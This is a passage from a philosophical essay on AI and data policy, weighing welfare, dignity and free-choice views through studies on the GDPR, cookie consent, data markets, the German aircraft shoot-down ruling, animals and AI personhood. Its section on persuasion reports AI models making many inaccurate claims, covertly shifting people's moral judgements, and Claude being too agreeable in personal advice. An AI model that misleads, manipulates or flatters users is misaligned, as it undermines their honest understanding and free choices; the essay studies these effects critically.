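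The evidence that small firms suffer most is more consistent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which the GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1% but didn't reduce their sales, with smaller firms bearing more of the burden. Demirer and colleagues also found that the cost of data rose less for larger firms. Some large firms may have benefited. In *Regulation as opportunity*, Cao and Kretschmer (2026) found that large American lenders and payment companies with more business in Europe had bigger increases in revenue and operating income after the law was introduced. If they gained because smaller rivals struggled, their customers may have had less choice as a result.

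*Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2026) compares data protection with usury laws, which save some people from ruinous loans by capping interest rates but prevent others from borrowing at all. Similarly, the GDPR reduced tracking but made it harder for consumers to find products. Someone who holds the welfare view would conclude that good intentions aren't enough to justify a rule.

### Benefits that nobody invoices

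Most of these studies measure what companies lost, because companies keep accounts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that, as a result, companies lobby against the costs they record, but nobody lobbies for benefits that go unrecorded. For example, no company records a profit when a violent man can't buy his former wife's location from a data broker.

Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, measured one such benefit. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people said no. Android phones kept the old system. Bian and colleagues compared American postal areas with different shares of iPhone users. Where the share was ten percentage points higher, complaints to the federal consumer finance regulator fell by 6.1% after the change.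 The fall was concentrated in complaints about frauds that depend on personal data, such as identity theft.

They estimated that the policy prevented about $274 million in fraud losses a year, or about 2% of the $12.5 billion that Americans reported losing to fraud in 2024. That would not by itself offset the cost of a law as expensive as the GDPR, and the policy was set by Apple, not a government. But privacy also prevents harms other than fraud, and a welfare calculation that leaves them out is incomplete by its own standard.

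### Replies from the dignity view

Defenders of dignity object that an average can hide serious harm to a few people. When software alone replaces loan officers in the example, the total cost falls by €39 per application. That figure is the same whether the remaining mistakes fall on applicants at random or mostly on people who have been in hospital. Utilitarians can reply that they count every loss in full, including lost homes, and some consequentialists give extra weight to people who are badly off. But even consequentialists who give this extra weight accept that enough small gains to other people can outweigh one person's loss, which defenders of dignity deny.

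Another reply is that people can't check the benefits they are told about. The applicant has only the bank's word that its software makes 200 fewer mistakes. The bank doesn't know either, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could learn by lending to a random sample of them, but few banks want to make loans they expect to lose money on. Similarly, the dispute over Google's app store arose because the researchers needed data that only Google held. If the organization that profits from a policy also controls the evidence for it, people have reason to want a protection that doesn't depend on that evidence. A utilitarian could accept this as an argument for independent audits.

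Some losses of standing may also not feel like losses. Janßen and colleagues studied which apps people chose and found no sign that users valued privacy. Apps that asked for more private data were, if anything, more popular. Yet citizens repeatedly say in EU surveys that they want a high level of data protection, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Users may not know what an app collects, or they may have stopped expecting anything better. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about people in lasting poverty, who may learn to want very little and so appear more content than their lives justify. A tenant whom software has refused ten times without giving a reason may not mind another refusal, but on the dignity view it wrongs her as much as the first did.

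Utilitarians who equate welfare with pleasure or satisfied desires have trouble explaining how the tenant is worse off. Those who think autonomy makes a life better, whether or not the person notices, can say she is worse off. But they then have to decide how much worse, and they can't work that out from her behaviour or feelings.

### Constraints that give way

Some philosophers accept moral constraints but think these give way when the stakes are high enough. On this view, a hospital normally may not use patients' records against their wishes, but it may do so to stop an epidemic that would kill thousands.

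It is hard to decide where to put the threshold. The American legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued that any particular number seems arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, the hospital may use the records when 1,000 people are in danger but not when 999 are. Defenders of thresholds answer that many sensible limits have no exact boundary. Some drivers are clearly too tired to drive, for example, even though nobody can say exactly when a driver reaches that point.

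A threshold view also depends on which benefits count towards the threshold. The hearings in the example cost €60,000, or €6 for each of the 10,000 applicants. If such small savings can be added together, a bank with enough applicants could always justify abolishing hearings. Some philosophers therefore hold that harms to others can be added together to override a person's claim only if each is roughly as serious as the harm that person faces. On that view, no number of €6 savings could justify refusing to hear someone who may lose her home, but a few lives saved by better medical research might justify using records without consent.

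### Choosing rules by their results

Rule consequentialists ask which general rules would make people's lives go best if nearly everyone accepted them, and they expect people to keep those rules even when breaking one looks beneficial. They may well recommend treating dignity as if it were an end in itself, because officials and companies misjudge consequences, often in their own favour, and because people can plan their lives better when they know that nobody will override their rights after recalculating the consequences.

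Suppose there are ten banks like the one in the example. At each of seven, hearings would reverse 100 wrongful refusals, for a net gain of €40,000. At each of the other three, hearings would reverse only 20, for a net loss of €40,000. Requiring every bank to offer hearings would produce a total gain of €160,000. Exempting banks where hearings aren't worthwhile could produce €280,000, but only if all seven admit that theirs are. Since the banks pay for the hearings and the applicants get most of the benefit, some of the seven will probably claim the exemption too. If more than three of them do, the rule without exceptions produces the larger gain.

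The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, himself a utilitarian, called it "rule worship" to follow a rule when you know breaking it would do more good. Rule consequentialists can reply that people who feel sure of this are often wrong, and that others can't rely on a rule that everyone breaks whenever they feel sure. This is a good reply to a bank that wants an exemption, but a weaker one to an independent regulator who has checked the figures at the three banks.

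A rule consequentialist and a defender of dignity could vote for the same law on hearings and enforce it the same way for years. If good evidence showed that hearings almost never changed a decision at any bank, and that applicants didn't care about them, the rule consequentialist would repeal the law, while the defender of dignity would keep it and have to explain to the other applicants why they should each pay €6 for it.

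## The case for leaving data and automation to people's own choices

The bank could let its customers settle that dispute by offering two loans, one with a right to a hearing and one without it that costs €6 less. If only people who expected to need a hearing bought the right to one, the extra charge would rise towards €60, the cost of each hearing. But applicants would still decide for themselves whether the right was worth the extra charge.

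On the free-choice view, AI policy should let people decide for themselves wherever it can. Suppose a woman with a rare disease wants to sell her medical records to a drug company for €500. A law that forbids the sale to protect her dignity fails to respect that dignity, because it overrides her autonomy. The same goes for a tenant who would rather have software assess him because letting agents keep reacting to his accent, and for a man with failing eyesight who wants an AI agent, a program that acts on his behalf, to pay his bills and choose his insurance.

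Kant gives this view some unexpected support. In a 1793 essay, he called a paternal government, one that decides how its citizens should be happy, the "greatest conceivable despotism". He thought people have duties to themselves, so he might have told the woman that she was wrong to sell, but he didn't think the state could force anyone to keep such duties. Mill reached a similar rule from utilitarian premises. He wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him, and that only preventing harm to others can justify compulsion.

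### A right to compute

Montana turned part of this view into law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computers for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines a compelling government interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that no less restrictive measure could achieve. *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, a paper from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, praises the Act for making freedom the default for algorithms and machine learning as well as hardware.

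A ban on AI agents for the sake of their users' dignity would probably fail this test. It would protect the man with failing eyesight from himself rather than protect the public, and a warning would restrict him less.

But the legislators based the right on property and free expression, and it applies only against the government. The bank has the same right to its scoring software as the man has to his agent. So if state officials ordered lenders to give refused applicants a hearing, a lender might use the Act to resist.

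### Selling personal data

People who want individuals to control their data often propose a market in it. In 2018 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl suggested that companies should pay people for their data, and that organizations resembling trade unions should bargain on their behalf. Someone whose posts a company wanted to copy would then receive an offer and could accept or refuse it.

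It is hard to know what price for personal data would reflect a person's own judgement. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked people how much money they would want for their Facebook data. The answers were 14–22% lower when people had to opt out of sharing than when they had to opt in. Showing a price range of $0–50 instead of $50–100 lowered them by 37–53%. People selling houses are also open to suggestion, and we don't treat that as a reason to stop them. But they can look up what nearby houses sold for, while most people have never sold their data and have only the buyer's form to go by.

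A more serious problem is that the writer would also be selling information about his family. Suppose an insurer offers him €1 for the thread about his father's illness, and he accepts because he doesn't mind who reads it. Keeping her own inherited risk secret was worth €100 to his sister, but the thread reveals most of it. The privacy she has left is worth only €20 to her, so she accepts when the insurer offers €25 for her records. If knowing her risk is worth €60 to the insurer, it gains €34 after paying them both, her brother gains €1 and she loses €75. Both sales were voluntary, but together the three of them are €40 worse off.

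I invented these figures, but the mechanism comes from a mathematical model by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues in *Too Much Data* (2022). They show that such leaks lower the price of data and lead people to share too much, and that under some conditions closing the market would make people better off overall. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. They propose instead that people share data through an intermediary. The model can't show how often real markets meet the conditions under which closing them would help.

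### What people do when somebody asks them

Websites already ask people for permission to track them with cookies, small files that record their browsing. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, paid American volunteers to install a browser extension that replaced the usual consent banners with six designs, shown at random, and then carried out each person's decision. On a neutral banner, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on websites the researchers had picked and 61% of the time during a week of ordinary browsing. Many people therefore freely agree to tracking, and legislators would be wrong to assume that nobody does.

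But many of the decisions depended on the banner's design. With the neutral design, 30.8% of participants made different choices on different websites, and with the full range of designs 68.9% did. Hiding the "reject" button behind an extra click cut rejections by 17.8% on the chosen websites and 9.4% in ordinary browsing, whereas changing colours had little effect. Closing the banner was the second most common response in ordinary browsing, and 52.2% of participants thought this meant refusing, although most American websites treat it as agreement.

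People in the experiment spent 7.34 seconds on a neutral consent banner, which adds up to about $4 of a person's time each week if every site shows one. Farronato and colleagues estimated that the best possible banner would be worth $0.60 a week more to each user than current American practice. That banner would treat closing it as acceptance, because so many people want to accept. Letting people choose once, in their browser's settings, would be worth about another $3.70 a week. The estimates leave out anything that one person's data reveal about others.

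*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) is less encouraging about banners. In an online experiment with 228 people, most agreed to every request, whether or not the design pushed them to. In a second experiment, with 255 people, the researchers used the same tricks to favour privacy. More people refused when refusal was preselected or agreeing took more effort, but they felt no more in control of their data than people in the first experiment. Privacy campaigners might welcome this result, but anyone who values autonomy should be uneasy about it, because a person who refuses just to save a click has no more made a considered choice than one who accepts for the same reason.

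### Persuasion and manipulation

A person can have good information and several options and still not choose freely if somebody has manipulated her. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, such as loneliness or a fear of missing out. Persuasion openly offers reasons that the other person can examine and reject. Coercion leaves someone no acceptable alternative, but the victim knows it is happening.

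People can rely on somebody else's judgement without being manipulated. For example, a man who signs whatever tax return his accountant prepares is not being manipulated, as long as he knows that he is relying on her and could check her work or stop using her services.

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that much of it works through claims of fact. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their minds. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models personal information about the participants added less than one point, although many people fear that AI will use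 what it knows about them to manipulate them.

In the most persuasive setups, the models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those were inaccurate. This looks like persuasion because anyone can check a fact, but hardly anyone could check that many claims while chatting, and someone who accepts a false one doesn't know what has changed her mind. The inaccuracy may not have been necessary for persuasion, since one model's claims became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. A rule against false claims might therefore leave honest persuasion nearly as effective as before.

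Getting people to act seems to work differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk to newer models about real petitions. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Instructing the model to use facts was the least effective of eight strategies. Another was to ask people for small commitments before larger ones, which probably works best on someone who doesn't notice it.

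However, the effect on signing was strongest among people who already supported the cause. A woman who has opposed nuclear weapons for years and finally signs a petition against them has acted on her own view, even if a chatbot prompted her. The participants were also paid to have the conversation, and few people would volunteer for one. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports another experiment, about giving to charity, in which people liked the AI's advice better than a human's, but neither changed what they did when the choice had real stakes.

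The experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes closest to manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it. Fifty-three people judged moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Their judgements moved in the intended direction, and had moved further two weeks later. They didn't realize that the chatbot was trying to influence them, and they found it no more convincing than a neutral one. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants, but the result shows why asking people whether they feel influenced is a poor safeguard.

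Warning people about AI persuasion beforehand may be a better way to protect them than restricting their choices. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers gave some participants a general warning before a conversation with a model that would try to change their views. The warning helped protect them, and it left them free to have the conversation and to change their minds.

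### Letting AI decide

People also ask AI for advice when no campaigner is behind it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 2,302 British adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of a control group who had talked about their hobbies. The advice did not leave people any happier in the long run than a chat about hobbies. That matters on the welfare view, but a defender of free choice can answer that people often take advice from friends with no better results.

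People who accept an AI model's advice may not have judged it to be good. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found that participants accepted a model's moral advice about as readily when it gave no reasons as when it gave good ones. Absurd reasons may have made them less willing to accept it. People seem to check roughly whether an answer is acceptable and then defer to it.

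Deferring to an AI can still be a free choice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, treat it as a problem only if it leads people to believe something false, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of them work. In most cases they could judge only the potential for such harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did next. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and some moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a few cases, users came back deeply regretting that they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, and made remarks like "it wasn't me".

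Users rated the risky conversations more favorably than average. Their ratings fell well below average when they had visibly acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they had visibly come to believe something false. A man may be grateful to a chatbot that has falsely convinced him his colleagues are spying on him. So defenders of free choice can't treat a person's satisfaction as proof that the choice was their own.

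Developers can reduce the risk without refusing to give advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that Claude was too agreeable in 9% of conversations where people asked what to do in their own lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. In tests on difficult conversations about relationships, a newer version was half as likely to do this. Some users told Claude they had come to it because they couldn't get or afford a professional.

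Those users had few options, which is a reason to give them more. Critics of the free-choice view may be right that a choice made for lack of alternatives isn't fully free, but a woman who asks a chatbot about her immigration papers because she can't afford a lawyer is no freer if the government bans the chatbot and still doesn't provide a lawyer.

### The charge of paternalism

Defenders of free choice call a rule paternalistic if it restricts people for their own good against their will. Most of the measures this evidence supports don't do that. A browser setting makes people's choice easier, and a ban on hiding the "reject" button restricts the company rather than the customer. So does a ban on covert manipulation, some forms of which the EU's AI Act already prohibits.

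Mill himself allowed some interference with choices based on a mistake. He thought we may pull back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows about the danger, he may generally cross if he likes. By the same reasoning, correcting the 52.2% who misunderstood the cookie banner helps them do what they meant to do.

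This reply can justify too much. If a choice counts only when a person is fully informed and free from all outside influence, hardly anyone has ever freely chosen a spouse or a mortgage, and officials could overrule almost everybody. The standard for choices about AI should be about as demanding as the one we apply to other important decisions. Even a mild measure, such as setting a default, can go wrong. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that since somebody has to set a default, it may as well be one that is good for people, provided they can easily change it. But privacy campaigners would probably set the default for cookies to "reject", while Farronato and colleagues' estimates support "accept".

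Some feminist philosophers think the free-choice view defines respect too narrowly. Seymour and colleagues contrast the philosopher Robin Dillon's "care respect," which includes responding to people's needs, with a Kantian respect that mostly avoids interference. Someone who confides only in a chatbot may need company more than he needs to be left alone. That is a good reason to visit him, but it doesn't follow that anyone should take the chatbot away.

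The case for limits is stronger when a choice affects other people, and such limits aren't paternalistic. Even on Mill's principle, a government could stop the writer from selling his family's medical history to an insurer, because it would be protecting his sister rather than him. Almost everything people disclose about themselves reveals something about others, and a law against every such disclosure would ban most memoirs, so the limit would have to depend on how serious the harm is.

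None of this settles what to do about someone who understands the choice, has alternatives and harms nobody else. Suppose the man with failing eyesight has a daughter who would gladly handle his affairs, but he prefers the agent. He also wants to sign a contract he can never cancel, because it is cheaper. Nozick thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery, so he could hardly have objected to the contract. Mill thought freedom did not include being "free not to be free", and a defender of dignity would probably agree. A law that let the man cancel would cost him the discount but allow him to change his mind in ten years. He could fairly call that paternalism, though he would still be free to keep the agent for as long as he liked.

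## Whether human dignity is too vague or too narrow to guide policy

The man who wants a contract he can never cancel might argue that a state that respects his dignity would let him bind himself. A legislator who wants to void the contract might also appeal to the man's dignity, on the grounds that nobody should be able to sign away the rest of his life. If both sides can appeal to dignity, it may not help us choose between them.

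### Macklin's objection

The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin made the best-known version of this complaint in a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, calling dignity a useless concept that "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On her view, a hospital that obtains informed consent, keeps records confidential and doesn't discriminate has done what dignity requires, so doctors could stop using the word without losing anything.

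Macklin gave little argument, but the encyclopedia entry describes a useful test from the philosopher Michael Rosen. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone is "free and equal in dignity and rights" from birth. Rosen asks what we would lose by shortening this to "free and equal in rights". The same test can be applied to the article about dignity and autonomy in the Council of Europe's AI convention. If Macklin is right, its drafters could have left out dignity without changing what any ministry has to do.

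Critics who call dignity too vague often cite assisted dying. Campaigners for legalization want people to be able to die with dignity, while many opponents hold that doctors must not end a dying person's life because her dignity is inalienable. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* finds two notions of dignity in use in England and France, respect for humanity and respect for autonomy. Holm, in *Undignified Arguments*, finds it strange that liberals have taken up dignity to argue for assisted dying after a long period in which British consequentialists and American pragmatists dismissed it as vacuous.

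Asking people when they have felt a loss of dignity doesn't narrow the idea down much. *A human right to assisted dying?* describes a researcher named Mann's list of dignity violations, which includes both rape and applauding at the wrong moment in a concert. A legislator can't prohibit everything on that list, and appealing to "dignity" won't help her decide which items to prohibit.

### Replies to Macklin

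One reply is that dignity and autonomy are not the same. If they were, a man who freely sold himself into slavery would lose no dignity, and neither would someone living in dire poverty whose choices everyone respected. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* argues that only some libertarians would accept this. Macklin's defenders can answer the slavery example, since Mill objected to such contracts on grounds of freedom alone. The poverty example is harder for them to answer, although they could describe such poverty as a violation of basic rights.

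Macklin's argument may also be too broad, because it would count against autonomy as well as dignity. Hofmann (2020), in *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated*, points out that people use "autonomy" and "respect for persons" just as vaguely. Researchers can't agree whether clicking on a cookie banner is an autonomous choice, but nobody concludes from this that autonomy is a useless concept.

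The philosopher Suzy Killmister (2010), in *Dignity: not such a useless concept*, defines dignity as the capacity to live by one's standards and principles. Suppose a patient has agreed to an operation and lies half-naked on a trolley in a busy corridor. The hospital hasn't overridden any of her decisions, but it has humiliated her, because she can't keep to her own standards of decency. Nobody can lose the capacity itself, but other people or bad conditions can take away the ability to use it, which explains how torture can violate dignity. Killmister's definition clarifies the dispute over assisted dying without settling it. She thinks both sides may have the same concept in mind. Some believe that terrible suffering makes it impossible to live by one's principles, and others believe that enduring it is a way of living by them.

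On this definition, someone who has never been able to form principles has no dignity. Killmister admits this, though she suggests that in practice we might treat every human being as having it. She also considers a racist patient who feels humiliated when a black doctor treats him. She accepts that this compromises his dignity but thinks the hospital should ignore his objection, because equality and the doctor's own dignity matter too. So her version of dignity has definite content, but it is not a constraint, because a hospital may weigh it against other things.

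Linda Barclay concedes more, agreeing with Macklin that the idea of an inner dignity everyone possesses is useless, according to BioEdge's *‘Human dignity’ is not ‘useless’* (2026). In her view, people have dignity when others follow the social norms for treating them as equals. In the abstract of *Dignitarian medical ethics*, Barclay recommends that philosophers learn from what patients report. Her account gives clear guidance about the bank. If wealthy customers can talk to a loan officer and everyone else gets only software, the bank is ranking people, and the refused applicant has a complaint about dignity. She probably has no such complaint if every customer gets only software.

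*Dignity as recognition respect* (Ryan, 2026) is the most recent reply to Macklin and discusses the hardest cases. Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup were infants with devastating brain injuries. Courts in the United Kingdom allowed doctors to withdraw treatment so that each could die with dignity. But the infants couldn't reason and probably couldn't feel. More treatment would not have changed their species or made their parents love them less, so it is hard to see which basis of dignity it threatened. Ryan concludes that treating someone with dignity means giving the morally important facts about them their proper weight and acting accordingly.

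That covers the infants, but Ryan takes the list of important facts from existing practice and from whatever moral theory one already holds. A banker who asked how to treat applicants with dignity would learn that he should consider them properly, and Macklin could say that he already knew that. Macklin's critics have shown that people use "dignity" for real wrongs that "autonomy" misses, but none of these three accounts supplies the fixed limit the dignity view needs.

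### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

German judges must treat dignity as a fixed limit because the country's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, makes it inviolable. They apply the object formula, which the jurist Günter Dürig developed from Kant in the 1950s. The Federal Constitutional Court wrote in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) that the state may not turn a person into "a mere object of the state".

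In January 2003 an armed man circled Frankfurt's bank towers in a hijacked plane and threatened to crash into one. He landed peacefully, but two years later Parliament passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if hijackers were about to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the court declared it void.

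The Basic Law lets Parliament limit the right to life by statute, but not dignity, so the passengers' right to life alone might not have been enough. The court held that the state would be treating the passengers, who were helpless and had done nothing to cause the danger, as objects if it killed them to save others. This is a good answer to Rosen's test, because without the word "dignity" the judges would have had to weigh the passengers' lives against those of the people on the ground.

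The court also rejected the usual arguments against that conclusion. It called the idea that passengers accept the risk when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". It held that people who will probably die within minutes have the same dignity as everyone else, and that describing hostages as part of the weapon denies that they are human. The state must also protect the people on the ground, but only by means the constitution permits.

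But the court found that neither dignity nor the right to life would rule out shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers. The attackers can save themselves by turning away, and holding them to the consequences of their choices treats them as responsible people. An unmanned aircraft has no one on board whose dignity could be violated.

The judges did not decide whether a pilot who fired anyway would be guilty of a crime, what the state may do in a war, or whether citizens might have to give up their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the state itself. They also gave other reasons for their decision. The minister would usually be acting on poor information, and the federal government had no power to use military weapons in such an emergency. The law would therefore have failed even without the argument about dignity, so it was void even for planes carrying only attackers.

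Shooting the plane down may not use the passengers at all. Their presence contributes nothing to the rescue, and the minister would much prefer an empty plane, just as the usher who shoved a spectator aside would have preferred an empty seat. The court rightly called the killing a means to save others, but that doesn't make the passengers themselves the means. The court's wider rule, that the state may not treat people in a way that calls into question their status as subjects, fits the case better because the state can violate it even when people are merely in the way.

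### What the formula decides about loans and posts

The wider wording fits the refused applicant, who also complained that nobody treated her as someone with reasons of her own. But the formula binds public authorities. The court has said that the state must also protect people's dignity against private parties, but it gives legislators wide discretion over how to do so. A German judge could therefore think the bank treats applicants badly and still not find that Parliament had to stop it.

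The case is stronger if a public office uses the same software to refuse disability benefits. But the test under the formula is still whether the office has denied the claimant's status as a subject, which the court requires to be decided case by case. The passengers could do nothing about their situation. A claimant who can appeal to an official with the power to change the decision is in a very different position, though a claimant whose letters go unread is closer to that of the passengers. The formula would probably rule out the worst system and leave legislators to choose among the others.

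Human dignity gives less help to a writer whose gardening advice is copied, because it doesn't settle whether the copying does anything to him. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court itself needed a more specific right for personal data, informational self-determination, which it recognized in its 1983 census judgment.

The formula is most useful for the woman with advanced dementia. The court holds that every person has dignity whatever their mental state, so she doesn't have to pass Killmister's test. If a publicly run nursing home sold film of her to a robotics company, with no benefit to her and nobody entitled to contest the sale on her behalf, it would be hard to describe the sale without saying that the home had treated her as an object.

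Macklin is therefore partly right, because dignity forbids only a few extreme acts and most of AI policy has to come from more detailed rules. But lawyers work with many vague standards. "Reasonable care" doesn't specify how fast to drive around a particular bend, yet courts have made it usable by deciding thousands of cases, far more than they have decided about AI.

### Animals and nature

Another objection is that dignity protects too few beings. Modi's example of a human-centred system, the assistant that advises Indian dairy farmers, affects cattle as much as people. Advice about a sick buffalo helps both the animal and the farmer. But suppose the assistant found that buffalo give more milk if they are tied up all day. If only people's interests count, farmers should tie them up.

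Singer and Tse (2022), in *AI ethics*, complained that their field rarely mentions animals, although AI affects them too. For a 2023 presentation, *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, they reviewed 77 courses on AI or computer ethics and found none that discussed animals. Of 72 statements of AI principles, only the Serbian government's did. They found far more discussion of the welfare of conscious machines, which were still hypothetical. According to *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024), they also argue that such statements wrongly suggest that benefits to humans justify the significant harm AI does to animals.

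Other surveys have similar findings. One in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* found that 76 of 84 sets of AI principles gave no attention to nonhumans. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, published in January 2026, still describes animals as morally and socially invisible. *AI Alignment*, a later paper by Singer, Tse and others, extends the criticism to the technical work of making AI follow human values, since a system could follow those values faithfully and still severely harm chickens.

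These findings show what authors leave out, but leaving something out isn't always denying it. A children's hospital exists for the sake of children, but its staff don't believe that adults are worthless. In the same way, a government can say that people are ends in themselves without implying that only people are. Kant made both claims. He called animals things and thought cruelty to them was wrong mainly because it makes us crueller to one another. Pope Francis, however, believed as firmly as Leo in human dignity and wrote in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'* that other living beings have a value of their own in God's eyes.

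Giving up the second claim still causes trouble for the first. If people have dignity because they can reason, the woman with dementia may have none. If she has it because she can suffer and enjoy company, a buffalo has it too. And if she has it simply because she is human, Singer would call that speciesism, a bias in favour of one's own species that he compares to racism. Killmister's practical suggestion helps, because officials who had to decide which human beings lack dignity would make terrible mistakes. That is a reason to include every human being without testing them, but it doesn't show that animals count for nothing.

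Utilitarians can account for animals most easily, because they can extend the welfare view to every creature that can suffer. This is hardest for the free-choice view, since a buffalo can't consent to anything and her owner can. A defender of dignity could hold that constraints protect persons, while animals' suffering is weighed along with other harms and benefits. Nozick called this position "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" and suspected that it gave animals too little.

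When legislators extend dignity to animals, it may protect them less than it protects people. Swiss law protects animals' dignity but allows people to cause them pain or distress if more important interests justify it, so a researcher may harm mice to develop a medicine. Dignity rules out such a trade-off for a person. *Slaying the Swiss Unicorn of Animal Dignity* applies Macklin's objection to animal dignity. Rules about pain and confinement would probably protect the buffalo better than a declaration of her dignity.

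Nature is harder to include, because a wetland has no experiences and can't be worse off in the way an animal can. Yet some people value biodiversity for its own sake, and they would object to a data centre that drained a wetland nobody visits or depends on. A policy that considers only people's interests would give weight to the wetland only because these people object.

### AI systems as possible persons

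Kant's argument excludes the buffalo but may not exclude a machine, because his formula protects the capacity to reason and set ends wherever it occurs. He took seriously the idea that rational beings might live on other planets.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make a similar argument from Rawls. Rawls counted someone as a full member of society if they had two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires feelings, so an AI system that experienced nothing could still be a person. They don't think current systems have these powers, or that future ones will have them unless developers deliberately build them in.

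They consider adding a requirement of feeling to Rawls's account, abandoning the account, or giving artificial persons the same rights as human ones. They tentatively prefer to accept artificial persons but work out anew what people and machines would owe each other, because the two would differ so much in what counts as one individual and what keeps it in existence. For example, a voting law written for people would make little sense for a program that its owner could copy a million times just before an election.

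Most of the debate has been about feelings instead. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Long, Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that there was a realistic chance that some AI systems would soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", and that companies should prepare. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further, arguing that on the major theories of wellbeing, some existing systems may have lives that go well or badly, perhaps even without consciousness. Their argument depends on the claim that wellbeing doesn't require consciousness, which many philosophers would reject.

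*From cacophony to hierarchy* also warns of the opposite mistake. If people wrongly believe AI systems are conscious, they may hesitate to control them, spend scarce money on their welfare, or become attached to products that exploit the attachment. It is also unclear which entity would have welfare, since one widely used model might be many separate subjects.

In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo denies that AI has experiences. If he is right, no AI system can suffer, and the strongest reason to worry about AI welfare disappears. But his denial wouldn't refute Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, whose account of an artificial person doesn't require experiences. To answer them, Leo would need his religious view that dignity comes from God, not from anything an engineer could build.

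*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* rejects legal personhood for AI and adds that developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood". Rejecting legal personhood makes sense even if AI can never have moral standing. Companies are legal persons although nobody thinks they have feelings, and a bank might try to escape liability by making its software legally responsible for the loans it refuses.

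The second demand would be pointless if only humans could ever deserve to be persons, so whoever drafted it must have thought that something else could. It is also a sensible precaution, because the signatories want people to be able to shut down any powerful system promptly, and that would be much harder to justify if the system were a person. If developers don't build systems that deserve to be persons, they won't have to choose between human control and a system's rights. Developers could probably comply, since Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect artificial persons to appear only by design. But if a developer built one anyway, the first demand would deny it legal personhood even though it deserved to be a person by the declaration's own standard.

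The refused applicant's claim to a hearing doesn't depend on denying anything to buffalo or machines, so none of this weakens it. But this could change how we see the man with failing eyesight who wants an agent bound to him for life. With today's agents, the contract limits only his own freedom. If a developer built an agent with both of Rawls's moral powers, the contract would also bind a second person, who had never agreed to it.

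## What follows for collecting data and training AI on it

The man whose posts a company copied to train its language model is undoubtedly a person, and he never agreed to anything either. But his dignity alone doesn't settle what the company may do with the posts. Courts and legislators have had to turn the idea of dignity into more detailed rules about data, and one of the most influential attempts began with a census.

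### The German census judgment

In 1983 West Germany planned to send census-takers to every household. Citizens' groups called for a boycott, partly because the census law let local authorities use people's answers to correct the registers of residents. The Federal Constitutional Court stopped the census two weeks before it was due to start and gave its judgment on 15 December.

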